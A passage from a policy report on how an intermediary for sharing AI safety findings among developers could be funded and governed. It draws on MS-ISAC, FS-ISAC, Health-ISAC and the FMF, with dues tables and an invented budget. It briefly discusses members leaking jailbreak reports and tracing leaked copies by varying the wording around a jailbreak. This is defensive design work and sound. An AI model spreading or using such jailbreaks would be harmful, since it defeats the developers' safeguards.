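Penalties are another weak point. MS-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* (2026), in the version for organisations whose state pays for them, lets either side end the membership if the other breaks an important obligation and doesn't put it right within 30 days of a written notice. This suits breaches that can be fixed, such as an unpaid bill, but a member that has leaked a jailbreak can't undo the leak and shouldn't keep its access for another 30 days. The MS-ISAC might be able to act sooner, because the agreement makes benefits conditional on compliance, but an AI intermediary should state plainly that it can suspend access the same day.

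The agreement also limits what the MS-ISAC and a member can claim from each other to the fees the member paid in the past 12 months. Since the state pays, the limit would be zero if the clause were read literally. Similar clauses are common in service contracts, and one may be necessary to get small towns to join. In an agreement between AI developers, such a clause would let a company whose secrets leaked recover almost nothing.

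If the FMF expelled one of its six members, it would lose a contributor and, if dues are equal, a sixth of its income. Members would know this, so they might not find the threat of expulsion very convincing. Smaller penalties are easier to use. The intermediary could restrict a member to summaries for six months, make it pay for an outside inspection or publish a finding that it broke the rules. The accused member's director shouldn't vote on any of these penalties.

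The intermediary also has to work out who leaked a report. It could change a few harmless words in each recipient's copy, so that a copy posted on a hackers' forum could be traced to the recipient. Rewording a jailbreak that depends on its exact text could stop it from working, but the intermediary could still vary the words around it.

### How existing bodies pay for themselves

| Body | Main source of money | Published or estimated figure |
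|---|---|---|
| FMF | Apparently equal dues | $3 million revenue in financial year 2025; about $500,000 per member |
| FS-ISAC | Dues that rise with size and risk | $50.9 million revenue in 2024 |
| Health-ISAC | Dues that rise with revenue | $2,400 to $95,000 a year per member |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute |
| CAISI | Government | Up to $10 million in the 2024 US budget |
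| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | $12 million in total |
| MS-ISAC | Government until 2025; now dues and subsidies | Fees that rise with a member's budget |

These figures cover very different work, including model testing by the two institutes and research funded by the AI Safety Fund. The FMF also publishes safety guidance, and its annual report puts 55% to 61% of its spending under "programs" but gives no separate figure for information sharing. In the year to June 2024 it spent $202,278 on lawyers, about a fifth of its total spending of $1.03 million and eight times what it spent on information technology. The FMF was writing its founding documents and working on the sharing agreement at around that time, so a new intermediary should expect large legal bills before it receives any reports.

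FS-ISAC shows how large a mature member-funded body can become. ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc* gives its 2024 spending as $45.9 million and its net assets as $21.3 million. According to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023), dues depend on each firm's exposure to cyber risk, which FS-ISAC judges from criteria such as assets, revenue and the number of customers for whom the firm clears payments or trades. Members may also have to pay small fees for exercises and conferences. An AI body could similarly base dues on how many people use a company's models, which would be a better guide to risk than its number of employees.

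Dues that rise with revenue can still weigh more heavily on small members. Under a fee schedule that Health-ISAC used in 2024, a hospital with $50 million in revenue paid $2,400, and a company with $100 billion paid $95,000. As a share of revenue, the hospital paid

(2,400 / 50,000,000) / (95,000 / 100,000,000,000) ≈ 50 times as much.

Health-ISAC offers special rates to non-profits and medical schools, which softens this.

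Philanthropy can pay for work that companies wouldn't choose to fund. The AI Safety Fund's donors included Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation as well as the FMF's founding companies. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The FMF then took over, so an association of AI developers now distributes money for independent AI safety research. This may work well, but the donors originally gave to a fund whose grants were more independent of the companies.

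Paid services are a useful extra source of income. CIS sells security products and spent roughly $1 million a month of its own money supporting the MS-ISAC in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A body can also get help in kind. In a pilot that CIS announced in September 2026, state and local organisations will use OpenAI's technology to find and fix weaknesses. The announcement doesn't mention payment. If the MS-ISAC later had to warn members about a flaw in an OpenAI product, it would need staff who could do so without asking the people running the pilot.

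### How the MS-ISAC lost its federal funding

The MS-ISAC began receiving federal money in 2005 and used it to offer free membership (Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’*, 2026). On 6 March 2025 the government cancelled funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis and help for members after an attack. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) paid for this work itself for nearly seven months. The remaining federal support ended on 30 September, and members then had to pay fees based on their annual budgets (CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*).

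Membership fell by about 70%, according to figures in Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026).

| | When federal funding ended | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Local and other organisations | 18,518 | About 5,595 |
| Total | 18,574 | 5,618 |

Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local organisations were cut off as a result. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership wasn't worth the money. The fall in membership is therefore not an exact measure of lost protection. Some towns had probably signed up because it was free and rarely read the warnings, and CIS has started by removing members that used few of its services.

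Membership would have fallen much further if some states had not bought it for all their local organisations. Eleven states had done so by February 2026 (StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026)) and fifteen by June. Their plans cover 2,895 local organisations, just over half the total membership. Small towns can therefore afford to belong, but hundreds of members can lose their place at once if one governor cuts the funding from the state budget.

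When a state pays for organisations to join, the membership agreement also allows the MS-ISAC to give the state their data with their names attached, on terms the organisations accept separately. A town may not mind its state knowing that hackers broke into the water office, but an AI developer would object strongly if a government agency gained the same right by paying for an intermediary.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) argues in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the change has had a minimal effect on its threat intelligence. This is plausible for collection, since CIS still gets data from around 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, with only slight declines. But CIS is assessing its own product, and its intelligence doesn't help towns that no longer receive it. Former members can still read some reports about two weeks after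 paying members do, and security advisories usually within 72 hours, but a phishing campaign may be over by then.

The change also disrupted the MS-ISAC's governance. In August 2025 its executive committee passed an emergency amendment that let committee members keep their seats even if their organisations hadn't paid. The amendment was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless the committee extended it. Volunteers from the membership are rewriting the charter for a member-funded body, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Interim Member Governance Board*.

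Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill to restore federal funding for MS-ISAC (GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026)). State and local governments can now use a federal cybersecurity grant to pay for membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

### An invented budget

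Suppose an AI intermediary costs $6 million a year and has six large members and thirty small ones. All the numbers here are invented.

| Arrangement | Each large member pays | Each small member pays | Income lost if one large member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | $166,667 | $166,667 | 2.8% |
| Scaled dues | $850,000 | $30,000 | 14.2% |
| Scaled dues with a 10% cap, plus $1.5 million in grants | $600,000 | $30,000 | 10% |

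Equal dues look safest only on the table's assumption that all thirty small members can afford them. If 24 of them leave, the remaining twelve members will bring in only $2 million. Each would have to pay $500,000 to restore the budget, and the six remaining small members would probably leave as well. The six large members would then have to pay $1 million each, and each departure would cut the body's income by 16.7%.

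Scaled dues keep the small members but give each large member more influence. If a large member threatened to leave over an embarrassing report, the director would risk losing $850,000 in dues. The other five large members could cover the loss by paying $170,000 more each, a 20% increase, but the director couldn't count on them because they might have wanted to stop the same report.

The 10% cap has to apply to grants too. A single government agency that supplied the whole $1.5 million would pay 25% of the budget, more than any company. Three unrelated funders could give $500,000 each, though finding three is harder and each will want its own progress reports.

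### Safeguards against pressure from payers

| Source of money | How it can distort the work | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal dues from a few companies | Staff avoid findings that embarrass any member | Independent directors and multi-year pledges |
| Scaled dues | The largest payers' problems come first | A cap on any payer's share, and votes that don't depend on dues |
| Government grants | Priorities change after an election, and officials may ask for names | Reserves and a written limit on what the funder can see |
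| Philanthropy | New projects get money more easily than routine checking | Long grants that cover ordinary running costs |
| Paid services | The best warnings go to customers | Free urgent warnings for everyone at risk |

Reserves can make up for the loss of one member but are poor protection against the loss of a main funder. With $3 million saved, the invented body could cover the $850,000 gap for about three and a half years, but it could run for only six months with no income. FS-ISAC's net assets equalled about five and a half months of its 2024 spending. The FMF had $974,676 in June 2024, some of it still owed by members. That would last about four months if it spent $3 million a year.

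Multi-year pledges give the director time to replace a funder that leaves. The FMF's three-year minimum helps, but if all six companies had joined on the same day, they could all leave on the same day. It would be better for two pledges to end each year. A company that leaves early because of an unwelcome finding should still owe the rest of its pledge.

Independent directors need some protection from the members they may have to criticise. Members could choose them for a single fixed term from an outside panel's list, and the body could publish their pay. It would help if at least one had run an ISAC and another had worked in a hospital. The MS-ISAC charter's rule against sending substitutes to committee meetings is also worth copying, because directors can't supervise the body if they keep sending junior colleagues in their place.

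Government could pay for small members without controlling the intermediary. It could give a small hospital a $30,000 grant for dues, which the hospital could spend elsewhere if the warnings weren't useful. The funding agency would get no seat and no right to see the hospital's reports. The grant could still end after an election, but the intermediary would lose $30,000 instead of most of its budget.
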